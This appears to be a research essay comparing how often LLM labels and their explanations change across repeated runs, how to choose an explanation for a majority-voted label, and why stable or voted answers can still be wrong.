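Suzuki's device assessments allow a comparison without embeddings or clusters, because each record contains a label, a comment and copied passages. Two runs count as citing the same passages if every quotation in one overlaps a quotation in the other at the same place in the same document. An overlap of one character is enough, so the method undercounts changes. A prompt counts as changed in a field if any two of its five runs on the same day differ in that field.

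The table shows how many of the 70 prompts changed on the first day. In each cell, the first number is for the provider's own interface and the second for a cloud platform (Google's Agent Platform, Amazon Bedrock or Azure).

| Model | Label | Cited passage | Comment | Passage changed, label constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 | 3 / 2 |
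| claude-haiku-4-5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 30 / 2 | 8 / 1 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 | 13 / 18 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 | 30 / 29 |
| gpt-6-astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 | 5 / 7 |
| gpt-6-luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 9 |

Through Anthropic's interface, claude-opus-5-5 changed its label on 11 of 70 prompts and its cited passage on 23, and it never gave a prompt the same comment in all five runs. Across all 980 cases (14 deployments with 70 prompts each), the label changed in 10%, the cited passage in 23%, the exact quotations in 29% and the comment in 74%. Explanations therefore change about two to seven times as often as labels, depending on which part of the explanation one compares. Formatting explains little of the change in quotations, since ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters removed at most six prompts from any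 deployment's count.

These counts, like the unanimity rate, depend on the number of runs, so it helps to compare pairs of runs as well. Averaged over all prompts and both days, two runs of claude-opus-5-5 through Anthropic's interface returned different labels about 8% of the time and different quotations about 35% of the time.

In one of Suzuki's examples, the label and the evidence changed together. The requirement was a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. One run of claude-opus-5-5 quoted the precision studies, which used ten meters, and answered "Satisfied". Another quoted the interference studies from the same document, found fewer than ten measurements and answered "Not satisfied". The other three runs answered "Cannot determine". The cited passages suggest that the runs differed on which study the requirement meant.

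The cited passages also differed between runs in 135 of the 879 cases where all five runs gave the same label. For claude-opus-5-5 through Anthropic's interface, this happened on 13 of 59 prompts with a constant label, and for claude-haiku-5-5 it happened on 30 of 57.

### A rule in the form

Part of the difference in stability between labels and passages comes from the instructions. Suzuki instructed the models to return no quotations with the label "Cannot determine". When a model switches between this label and "Satisfied", the cited passages normally change as well, because the list for "Cannot determine" has to be empty. In 81 of the 101 cases in which the label changed, at least one run returned "Cannot determine". If the rule forced a change of passage in all 81, the passage still changed for some other reason in at least 143 cases. That is 1.4 times the number of label changes, compared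 with 2.2 times in the raw counts.

The remaining difference comes mostly from Anthropic's models. Claude-haiku-5-5 accounts for 59 of the 135 cases where the passage changed but the label stayed the same. In all four OpenAI deployments, such cases were less common than label changes. Gpt-6-luna through Azure, for example, had 9 such cases and 18 label changes.

But the same rule also hides variation. If a model answers "Cannot determine" in all five runs, there are no passages to compare, so the prompt counts as stable in both fields. In Suzuki's own pipeline, 356 of 776 assessments ended with this label. If the commercial models used it similarly often, the share of changed passages among records that contain evidence is much higher than the share in the table.

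The difference in stability between labels and cited passages also depended on the conditions. Suzuki sent the models 49 shorter prompts, each with six extracts that a search had picked as relevant. Claude-opus-5-5 through Anthropic's interface changed its label on 4 of them and its cited passage on 22, while gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's interface changed its label on 7 and its passage on 30. Perhaps several of the six extracts contained the necessary fact, which would make the choice between them fairly arbitrary. With reasoning turned off, however, gpt-6-luna's labels were about as unstable as its passages. It changed its passages on 42 of the original 70 prompts through each of its two routes, and its labels on 42 through one route and 43 through the other.

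The pattern also appears without sampling. In the earlier test without batch-invariant kernels, Qwen3-32B changed its cited passages on 24 of 57 prompts and its label on only 4. The difference was small for Gemma 4 31B, which changed its cited passages on 8 of 70 prompts and its label on 5.

### "What" questions and "why" questions

Some studies report unstable explanations without measuring a label at all. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, almost all the answers are free text, and the comparison is between types of question. The researchers sorted the 44 questions by their wording and averaged the cosine similarity over the 28 pairs of runs:

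| Type of question | Number of questions | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 0.921 |
| Descriptive ("what", "which") | 23 | 0.750 |
| Evaluative | 5 | 0.586 |
| Explanatory ("why", "explain") | 13 | 0.551 |

The other two questions had yes-or-no answers. The researchers call the drop of 0.199 from descriptive to explanatory questions the "justification penalty". Comparing single answers from four different models gave almost the same drop, 0.192. Comparing a human's answers with the models' gave a drop of 0.095, from a lower score on the descriptive questions. The drop therefore seems to come at least partly from the questions, not only from DeepSeek's instability.

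The contrast between 0.92 and 0.55 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The higher figure comes from a single question, which asked for the paper's publication reference and has essentially one correct answer. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how often the runs agreed, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of the reasons matched. Answers about data sources will repeat the same names whatever else they contain, so their baseline similarity would be higher than that of answers about motives. All the runs also concerned the same paper.

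Two answers can agree and still have low similarity. When asked why the modellers had not used certain data, the human wrote that the question did not apply because they had used data whenever it existed. DeepSeek also answered that it did not apply, but cited the form's numbering as the reason. The researchers note that these answers have the same content. They also point out that the least stable questions were about why something was missing, which published papers often explain poorly. For such questions, variation between runs may be a useful sign that the source is vague.

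### Citations in court judgments

Legal references are easier to compare than prose, because two runs either cite the same article of a law or don't. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (*From Judgments to Issues*, 2026) used DeepSeek V3 to turn Italian tax-court judgments into structured records. For each legal issue a court decided, the model recorded the question, the outcome, the relevant facts, the legal references and the judge's reasoning. They ran the extraction twice on 50 judgments at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and a tax-law expert matched the issues and references from the two runs.

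The two runs found the same set of issues in 30 of the 50 judgments. Overall agreement on issues, measured by F1, was 78.3%. On the 63 issues that both runs found, agreement on references was 73.2%, and for seven of these issues the runs shared no references.

Piccioli and colleagues compared only issues and references, although the records also contain a label, the side that won each issue. An issue is itself free text that the model has to select and formulate, so this is not a comparison of labels with explanations. The study is useful here mainly because two experts who had developed guidelines together also annotated 20 of the same judgments independently. Their agreement was 88.1% on issues and 97.1% on the references given as evidence. The experts agreed more on references than on issues, while the model's two runs agreed slightly less on references. At least for this task, ambiguity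 in the source doesn't fully explain why the model's references are unstable.

However, the difference in references is somewhat exaggerated because both experts received the same wording of the issue before listing the relevant references, while each run of the model worked from its own wording. The comparison of runs also counted every cited document separately, although one entry can contain several.

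Piccioli and colleagues compared the runs before applying a filter that removes invented references. Experts had found that 31 of the 264 references in the first run (11.7%) were not genuine. If the second run contained the same proportion and none of these references matched, removing them all would raise agreement from 73% to about 83%, still well below 97%. The gap on issues is less certain because the margin of error for the experts' 88.1% extends down to 79.2%.

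### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

A yes-or-no field has two possible values, while an explanation has countless ones. Suppose a judge chose its verdict by tossing a coin and its word count by picking one of ten numbers at random. Over 90 runs, the most common verdict would appear about 54% of the time on average, and the most common word count about 15%. The verdict would look almost 40 percentage points more stable, even though both fields were random.

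The comparison also depends on how reasons lead to labels, not just on the number of options. If each reason determines the label, two runs that give the same reason must also give the same label, so agreement on labels can never be lower than agreement on reasons, however reliable the model is. For example, an incident report might support four reasons equally well, three of which lead to "moderate" and one to "severe". If each run picks a reason at random, two runs give the same reason 25% of the time and the same label 62.5% of the time. The label looks steadier here only because "moderate" groups three reasons together.

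This argument doesn't fully explain the real data. It assumes that a reason always leads to the same label, but runs 1 and 5 in the severity example give the same reason for different labels. The same must happen in some of Suzuki's records, since gpt-6-luna without reasoning changed its label on more prompts than it changed its evidence. Grouping also can't explain why two tax-law experts agreed on 97% of references and two runs of a model agreed on 73%, because the experts and the model chose from the same large set of references.

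Comparing wording is the least informative test, because comments whose wording changed on 70 of 70 prompts may still have given the same reasons every time. Comparing cited passages is a better test. After allowing for the rule about "Cannot determine", cited passages changed only modestly more often than labels, though the difference is still real for several models.

### Harmless and harmful variation

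A change in an explanation matters most when the two versions cannot both be true. In the severity example, explanations 1, 2 and 5 give the same reason, explanation 3 contradicts them, and explanation 4 adds a compatible one. The five runs form ten pairs:

| Relation between the two explanations | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same reason | 3 |
| Different but compatible reasons | 4 |
| Contradictory facts | 3 |

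*(Invented example.)*

The labels agree in six of the ten pairs. The explanations agree in only three pairs if the reasons must be identical, which makes them much less stable than the labels. If the four pairs with compatible reasons also count, the explanations agree in seven and are slightly more stable than the labels. Similarity scores cannot determine whether compatible reasons should count as agreement.

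The word counts are the clearest case of harmful variation in the published results. If one run counts 185 words in a review and another counts 192 in the same review, at least one is wrong. The verdict doesn't change because both numbers are under the limit, but the record contains a false statement that someone might later rely on. Shergadwala suggests that the judges invented these numbers afterwards to justify their verdicts. That is uncertain, because the form asked for the justification before the answer. The judges may instead have estimated the length, which is usually accurate enough for a yes-or-no answer but not for an exact figure.

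The other scores in that study mix the two kinds of variation. Citing "transform" in one run and "lead" in another is harmless if both words appear in the text and both express action, but it would lower the score in the same way as citing a word the text doesn't contain.

In Suzuki's comparison, the set of documents cited by claude-opus-5-5 through Anthropic's interface changed between runs on 11 prompts and the cited passages changed on 23, so on about half of those 23 prompts the runs cited different places in the same documents. For claude-haiku-5-5, the cited documents changed on 32 of its 42 prompts. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the collection often includes both a manufacturer's summary of a device and the FDA's, and the two may describe the same study. The comparison doesn't show whether the changed evidence still supports the label. Someone with expertise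 would have to read the passages to find out.

The court records allow a partial answer, because a program can check whether a reference appears in the judgment. An invented reference is harmful in any run, but a real one that only one run cites may be a legitimate choice, since courts often mention several provisions and the prompt asked for the relevant ones. Piccioli and colleagues did not sort the differences between runs this way. The seven issues without a common reference would be a good place to start.

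The low cosine scores on "why" questions could reflect different wording, additional reasons or contradictions. The researchers use the score only as a rough sign of shared topics.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare their stability, labels and explanations should come from the same runs on the same items, and both should be scored by pairwise agreement. The explanations also need to be in a form where two runs can clearly agree or disagree. A team could list a few possible deciding facts for each incident report, such as "needed hospital care" or "no lasting injury", and have people mark which one each explanation relies on. Differences in wording would then not affect the score, and the number of options would be closer to the number of labels. Both scores also need a baseline, which is the agreement between outputs for different items.

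People should also sort pairs of explanations into the three categories above. The share of contradictory pairs is the closest equivalent to label disagreement, because each counts only answers that cannot both be right. Two runs per item are enough to estimate pairwise agreement, so 300 items would give only 300 pairs to read. With that sample, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

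The result should not depend on rules that link one output field to another. If one label requires an empty evidence list, the team should report separately on the items for which every run returned evidence. It could also drop the rule and ask the model for the most relevant passages, even when they don't settle the question.

Finally, at least two people should independently fill in the form for the same items. If they also agree on the label more often than on the reason, that part of the gap comes from the task. The tax-court study shows that this comparison can be informative, but it would need to include the outcome label and give the experts and the model the same wording of each issue. Some items should also be designed to have only one valid reason, such as an invented incident report with a single fact that bears on severity, so that any change of reason would be an error.

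## Which explanation should accompany a label chosen by vote?

A majority vote selects a label but doesn't determine which explanation should accompany it. In the severity example, four runs returned "moderate". The explanations from runs 1 and 2 cite the patient's hospital care, run 3's explanation contradicts theirs, and run 4's gives a different reason. If the record has one explanation field, the team needs a rule for filling it.

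| Option | Preserves | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| First run that agrees with the vote | A real explanation, written together with the label | Any sign that other runs gave different reasons |
| Medoid (the explanation most similar to the others on average) | A real explanation | Less common reasons; the choice may depend on phrasing |
| All explanations | Every reason and every contradiction | The reader's time |
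| Summary written by a model | The main reasons, in readable form | Possibly the rarer reasons, and the link to any particular run |
| Only claims made by more than half the runs | The best-supported claims | Rarer reasons, and often the argument that connects the claims |

### Using the explanation from one run

Repeated runs are interchangeable, so choosing the first run that agrees with the vote is effectively choosing at random among the runs that agree. Its explanation therefore varies as much as that of any single run with the same label.

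The explanation can be chosen by score instead of by run order. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an image supports a sentence. Two models produce 12 candidate answers, each with a justification, and a small classifier predicts the final label from the pattern of candidates. The system then attaches the justification from the candidate that gave this label the highest score. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the label, not the quality of the justification. If no candidate chose the final label, the system returns the label alone. That rule would also suit the earlier incident form, where voting field by field produced a combination that no run had returned.

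The medoid seems a more principled choice, but it depends on the similarity measure. The table gives each explanation's mean Jaccard index for words.

| Explanation | With the other "moderate" runs | With all other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 5 | – | 0.50 |

*(Invented example.)*

Among the four "moderate" runs, the medoid is explanation 3, the only one in which the patient did not need hospital care. It ranks above explanation 1 because it shares the word "no" with explanation 4, which uses it in "no lasting injury". If run 5 is also counted, explanations 1 and 5 tie for first place, so a run that voted for "severe" changes the explanation for "moderate". Comparing reasons instead of words would produce a tie between explanations 1 and 2, either of which would be a sensible choice.

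Even a central response is not necessarily more accurate than an ordinary one. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of selection on two sets of prompts that a model should refuse. One set contained false assumptions, and the other asked for references to support false claims. For all three models in the main comparison, the selected response's hallucination score was within 0.04 of the average for single responses.

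A language model can also make the selection. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the sampled answers into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. This extended voting to free text. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, the method scored 90.2% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, which tests open-ended answers for truthfulness, it scored 67.7%, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model chose among 16 samples, perhaps because the model counted imperfectly.

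Shuffling the candidates hardly changed the average scores, although it may have changed which answer the model picked for a particular question. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the selected summary's word overlap with human-written summaries rose by about two points. More detail is a doubtful goal for a record, since each extra claim could be wrong. The prompt should contain only explanations from runs that returned the winning label, or the model may select an argument for a label that lost.

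### Keeping only well-supported claims

Merging starts by splitting each explanation into claims and counting the runs that make them. In the severity example, the counts are:

| Claim | "Moderate" runs (of 4) | "Severe" runs (of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot advised waiting | 3 | 1 |
| The patient needed hospital care | 2 | 1 |
| The patient needed no hospital care | 1 | 0 |
| There was one victim | 1 | 0 |
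| There was no lasting injury | 1 | 0 |

*(Invented example.)*

If a claim must appear in more than half of the four "moderate" runs, only the advice to wait remains, and that doesn't explain why the case is moderate. If exactly half is enough, the claim about hospital care remains too, and the result matches explanation 1. Counting all five runs has the same effect, but only because the run that rated the case "severe" gives the hospital care claim its majority.

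As with votes on separate fields, merging explanations can also produce a combination that no run gave. This is harmless if the claims are compatible. But suppose three runs choose from three claims: "the clinic admits everyone with a positive test", "his test was positive" and "the clinic did not admit him". If each run makes a different pair of these claims, every claim has majority support. Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot.

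A model that writes a summary could detect such a conflict, but it could also obscure it or leave out the less common view. Most evidence on this concerns human opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that summaries may suppress minority views even when they are semantically similar, so a similarity score might not reveal the loss.

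Ghosh and colleagues compared a model-written consensus with a more mechanical method. Their program aligns five responses word by word, uses a model to group differing passages that mean the same, and keeps the passages found in at least a chosen share of the responses. A model then repairs the grammar. When prompts contained a false assumption, single responses from Qwen2.5-72B had an average hallucination score of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the model-written consensus and 0.07 for the mechanical method with the share set to one half (lower is better). When prompts requested false references, the scores were 0.66 for single responses, 0.29 for the model-written consensus and 0.08 for the mechanical method.

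The mechanical method improved mostly by declining to answer more often, which it does when the surviving passages are too fragmented. In the severity record, an empty explanation would also be better than "The chatbot advised waiting". *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) describes an earlier method that splits responses into sentences, groups similar ones, keeps the most consistent groups and writes an answer from them. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the finer alignment gave more supported facts and a higher share of true ones. But they warn that recombining passages may not suit step-by-step reasoning, because the parts have to follow from each other.

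### Reasoning Consensus

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, try to preserve those links. They gave each question to four open-weight models, three times each, and collected 12 reasoning traces, which are the texts in which the models work towards an answer. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns each trace into a graph that links every step to its premises.
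2. An embedding model groups similar steps from different traces, and a language model checks which of them make the same claim.
3. The program gives each step a weight.
4. It selects the answer with the highest weight and follows the strongest premises back from it. The result is the consensus explanation.

The weight of a step $c$ that has premises is

$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\cdot\max_{P}\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} W(p)$$

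where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of traces that contain the step and each $P$ is a set of premises that at least one trace gives for it. A fact taken from the question has no premises, so its weight is simply its share. If 8 of 12 traces contain a step and its strongest set of premises has an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 0.33. An answer therefore scores well if many traces reach it by the same route.

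The check in the second step treats a claim and its negation as different, so it should keep explanations 1 and 3 in separate groups. In one set of runs, accuracy was 69.9% with the check and 67.5% without it, because embeddings alone merged steps with similar wording but different content, such as the same calculation with different numbers.

The method is hardly better than a vote at choosing the label. Across 1,619 questions on law, science, medicine, stories and logic, each tested three times, its accuracy was 69.4%. Majority voting on the same traces reached 69.0%, and two methods in which models respond to each other's answers reached 69.5% and 70.3%. The graph helped mainly with ties, which made up 5.3% of the cases. It chose the right answer in 49.4% of ties, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. The uncertainty range for this 8.6-point difference is wide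 (0.4 to 16.9 points).

Parulekar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare each consensus explanation with a randomly chosen route to the same answer through the same graph. The judge preferred the consensus 57% of the time, or 61% after adjusting for its strong bias toward longer texts. This suggests widely shared steps make a somewhat better argument. But both explanations came from the merged graph, so the comparison doesn't show whether a merged explanation is better than one a model actually wrote.

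They also tested whether people could follow the results. Eighteen graduate students each looked at six questions, two in each of three formats. The students had to identify the main reasoning behind the majority answer and the point where the other answer diverged.

| | Twelve traces with vote count | Debate transcript | Consensus graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 82% | 79% | 82% |
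| Median time per question | 5.1 min | 4.4 min | 3.4 min |
| Median effort (1 to 5) | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Fourteen of the 18 preferred the graph for future use. Its advantage over the vote count was statistically significant for effort (p = 0.015) but not quite for time (p = 0.06). The graph format included the best argument for the minority answer, so it was brief without hiding the disagreement. Readers did not have to judge whether the majority answer was right, which someone reviewing an incident record would need to do.

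The published examples also show the risks of merging. For a question about assigning three people to two tasks, no single trace contained every step of the consensus explanation, and two of the traces containing one of those steps had chosen a different answer. In a medical case, the answer was correct but the explanation contradicted itself, naming omphalocele in a step that six traces shared and gastroschisis, a different birth defect, in its conclusion.

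The same answer can also have several good explanations, so a single "best-supported" one can leave out an equally valid argument. For one physics question, four traces calculated a probability of 1/3 in one way and four in another. Across all the questions, the consensus explanation and the random alternative typically shared only 29% of their steps.

### The Rashomon explanation set

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is a group of different models that predict about equally well. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) extends the idea to explanations. Its Rashomon explanation set contains explanations that are close to the true relationships in a dataset and let a model predict almost as well as the best one. These explanations cover general patterns, such as why bank customers leave, rather than a single label.

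To find such explanations, a language model writes rules based on labelled examples. It then predicts outcomes from the rules and revises its instructions in light of the errors. Li repeats this from differently worded prompts and hides a random fifth of the data's features in each round, so that the explanations vary. Another part of the system merges them:

1. It splits each explanation into claims, such as "high balance raises churn risk when tenure is low".
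2. It matches claims with the same meaning and records the share of explanations that contain each one.
3. It keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

Li tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese live-streaming platform, by predicting whether a user would click on a stream. Accuracy was 75.5% with one explanation, 76.5% with ten and 77.1% with fifty, and it did not rise with a hundred. An irrelevant explanation of the same length gave only 71.1%, so the content of the explanations mattered. On the bank data, going from ten explanations to fifty raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.1%.

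These results support combining explanations, but they provide less evidence for the majority rule. Li's ablations vary the number of explanations but not the threshold, so a rule that kept claims with 30% support might have done as well. Li argues that a claim found in many independently produced explanations probably reflects a real pattern. This argument is weaker for repeated runs of one request, because every run has the same prompt and may share the same misreading. Li could also test explanations by using them to predict known outcomes, but explanations of an incident report cannot be tested this way.

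### What to store with the label

For a short form, an explanation from a run that returned the winning label seems best, chosen for its well-supported claims. In the severity example, that means explanation 1 or 2. But the team should first check the report to resolve the contradiction with explanation 3, because the report may state whether the patient needed hospital care, and a vote shouldn't decide a fact that someone can look up.

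The record should also contain the number of votes for each value, including invalid ones, and identify the run that supplied the explanation. In content analysis, *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) similarly stores the individual labels from 11 models beside the majority label, and its software can add a score for the top label's lead over the second.

A vote count shows how many runs chose the label, but not how many gave the same explanation. "Moderate, four of five" next to explanation 1 could make a reader think that four runs cited hospital care, when only two of those four did. Storing the number of runs that made each claim prevents this misunderstanding. *RELIC* (2023) describes an interactive tool that helps readers compare the claims in a generated text with other responses from the same model. Participants in its user study found the tool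 useful for checking the text. Claim counts measure agreement between runs, but they don't establish whether a claim played any part in producing the label.

### Keeping or dropping dissent

Dissenting explanations can help an auditor find an error that the vote missed. One of the legal questions used by Parulekar and colleagues depended on whether Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother. Eight of the 12 traces reversed the relationship and gave the wrong answer, while the other four were right. Both the vote and the graph returned the wrong answer, but the graph kept the correct argument, so a reader could find the mistake by checking one step. In 80% of the cases where both methods were wrong, at least one trace had the right answer. But 12 guesses will often include the right answer by chance. Vethiappan and colleagues point out that with three possible labels, 12 random guesses would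 include it 99.2% of the time.

Showing readers a dissenting explanation can also make them less likely to accept a wrong label. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati asked 178 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a model that was wrong on 8 of 20 reviews. Some saw only the model's prediction, explained by highlighted words. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction, explained the same way. The second group followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, so they may also have rejected some correct predictions.

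Showing more information did not have the same effect by itself, since participants who saw one model's evidence for both sides followed wrong predictions more often than those who saw two models disagree. Reingold and colleagues chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so their results are most relevant to borderline items. They also used word highlights from simple classifiers, and sentences written by a language model may affect readers differently.

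The main objections to showing dissent are the extra computation and reading time. Reasoning Consensus used 4.1 times as many tokens as a vote on the same traces, about half of them to turn traces into graphs. Reading all 12 traces took about five minutes per question, which is too long for thousands of routine reports. Some dissenting explanations are also wrong. If the incident report clearly describes a hospital stay, printing explanation 3 beside the label would only confuse the reader.

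However, these costs arise mainly from analysing and displaying the explanations. The team has already completed the runs, so it can log the original records without further model calls. It can then show a dissenting explanation only when the vote is close or when two explanations contradict each other on a fact that affects the label. Finding such contradictions takes extra checks, but a form with one-sentence explanations and five runs has at most ten pairs to compare.

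## Does a stable label or explanation show that the answer is right?

A stable label or explanation can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilograms too high. Modal share, pairwise agreement and explanation similarity all measure reliability, or how closely the runs agree with each other. Measuring validity, or whether the answer is right, requires something outside the runs, such as an expert's label or a fact in the source document.

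Low reliability limits validity. If two runs return different labels for a field with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If two runs agree on 60% of items, both can be right on at most 60%. When each run is right with probability $p$ on an item, both are right with probability $p^2$, so the average of $p^2$ across items is at most 0.6 and a single run is right at most 77% of the time ($\sqrt{0.6}$). However, a model whose runs always agree can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

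### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument that voting finds the truth comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply it to people who put the same question to several AI models, or to one model several times. The simplest version has these premises:

- The question has two possible answers, one of which is right.
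- Every voter is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is greater than 1/2.
- The voters are independent, so one voter's mistake on the question doesn't make another's more likely.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of 14 is right 94% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a lower bound for an odd number of voters $n$:

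$$1 - e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

By the same reasoning, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right if $p$ is below 1/2. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 5 is right 32% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 2% of the time. With more than two labels, the right one doesn't need half of the votes on average, but it must be more frequent than each of the others for a large vote to favor it.

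Repeated runs satisfy the independence premise better than most human juries do. As Sasahara and colleagues note, runs of one model on one item with fixed settings are independent draws from the same distribution. The premise that fails is $p > 1/2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which this model returns the right label for this item. If the model misreads an incident report, $p$ may be 10%. More runs then show with increasing certainty which label the model favours, but they provide no evidence that the label is right.

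Majority voting can leave errors uncorrected even when average accuracy is high. Suppose a model assigns one of two labels to each of 100 reports. On 80 of them, it returns the right label in 95% of runs. On the other 20, it does so in only 10%, perhaps because it misunderstands the definition of "severe". A single run is right 78% of the time on average. A vote of five runs is right about 80% of the time, and adding more runs doesn't improve on this. If the model were right in 78% of runs on every report, a vote of five would be right 93% of the time, and larger votes would approach 100%.

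The runs therefore share their errors across the whole set. A run is wrong 22% of the time overall, but if one run is wrong about a randomly chosen report, a second run is wrong about it 75% of the time. Aksu states the general result that shared causes of error put a lower limit on a vote's error rate if they can push the voters' accuracy below chance. In the example, that limit is 20%.

Votes from different models help only as far as the models make different mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve models compared pairs of chatbot responses that people had also compared. In 8.9% of cases, the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected. Their majority vote scored slightly lower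 than the best judge alone, with a macro-F1 (an average of F1 over the possible verdicts) of 48.9 against 49.4.

### Confidence from the vote margin

The jury model also gives the probability that a particular majority is right. Suppose that $a$ voters chose one answer and $b$ chose the other, with $a$ greater than $b$, and let $q = 1-p$. If the majority is right, the probability of this exact pattern of votes is $p^a q^b$. If the majority is wrong, it is $q^a p^b$. With both answers equally likely in advance, the probability that the majority is right is

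$$\frac{p^a q^b}{p^a q^b + q^a p^b} = \frac{1}{1+(q/p)^{d}}$$

where $d = a - b$ is the margin. Sasahara and colleagues point out that only the margin matters, not the number of votes. For $p = 0.7$, a vote of four to one is right with probability 93%, and so is a vote of eight to five. A narrow win lowers confidence. A majority of 14 such voters is right 94% of the time before anyone sees the count, but only 84.5% of the time when the count turns out to be eight to six.

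The formula requires independent voters, two equally likely answers and a known $p$ for the item. With repeated runs, $p$ is hard to know. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.7, a four-to-one majority has a 7% chance of being right, not 93%. We can't tell from the votes which case applies, because a model that is right in 70% of runs and one that is right in 30% produce four-to-one splits equally often.

An average from a benchmark is a poor substitute. In the example with 100 reports, using the average of 0.78 gives a 99.8% chance that a unanimous vote of five is right. The true figure is 84%, because all five runs also agree on many of the reports the model gets wrong.

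A split vote also doesn't show that the majority is wrong. If 20 independent voters are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, even though at least two voters disagree with it about 61% of the time.

### Errors that survive the vote

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting makes the result worse. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered every question at least 64 times. For each question, the paper compared the chance that a single run is right with the chance that a vote over 64 runs is right.

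Voting lowered this chance on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and on 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna reserved for testing predictions made in advance, voting lowered the chance on similar shares of the questions, and Qwen's average accuracy did not rise.

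These percentages overstate the harm. If the right answer appears in 5% of runs, a large vote almost never returns it, so the question counts as harmed even though its accuracy fell by only about five percentage points. The count therefore mostly reflects how often a model's most common answer is wrong, which is bound to be high for models that get about a third of the questions right. But some losses were large, up to 47 points for Qwen.

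A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, but it can give them just as consistently. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study of financial questions by Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind BERTScore), in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Rewording a question usually changes more answers than repeating it does, so repeated runs would probably have revealed even fewer of these errors.

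Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found errors that were almost perfectly stable. They had two models predict how thousands of participants in a US election survey had voted for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020, given each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of people. But about 15% of its predictions for 2020 were wrong, so it must have repeated at least 95% of those errors in every run.

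Five runs did no better than one, with Claude's accuracy for 2020 at about 85% either way. For both models in every election, the largest error in the predicted Democratic vote share of any racial or ethnic group showed no statistically detectable difference between one run and five. Claude also consistently put the Democratic share too low among men, by 8.5 to 10.6 points, and too high among women, by 3.3 to 8.6 points. Deleting gender from the prompt reduced the larger of these two errors by 42% for 2020, without a significant loss of accuracy.

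No model could have predicted every vote, because two people with the same description can vote differently. Five identical answers are also misleading because they make the prediction look certain when the description doesn't determine the vote.

In Riasat's *When Stability Fails* (2026), some models consistently gave wrong answers even though the right ones followed from a table in the prompt. The table listed statistics on how strongly each gene's activity differed between experimental conditions. Riasat compared the genes selected by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 with those selected by DESeq2, a standard statistical program. In one task, the models had to choose the top 20 from a group of borderline genes, and each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched DESeq2's exactly. GPT-5.2's list had a Jaccard index of 0.14 with DESeq2's, which means about five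 genes in common if both lists had 20. Claude's list had no genes in common with DESeq2's.

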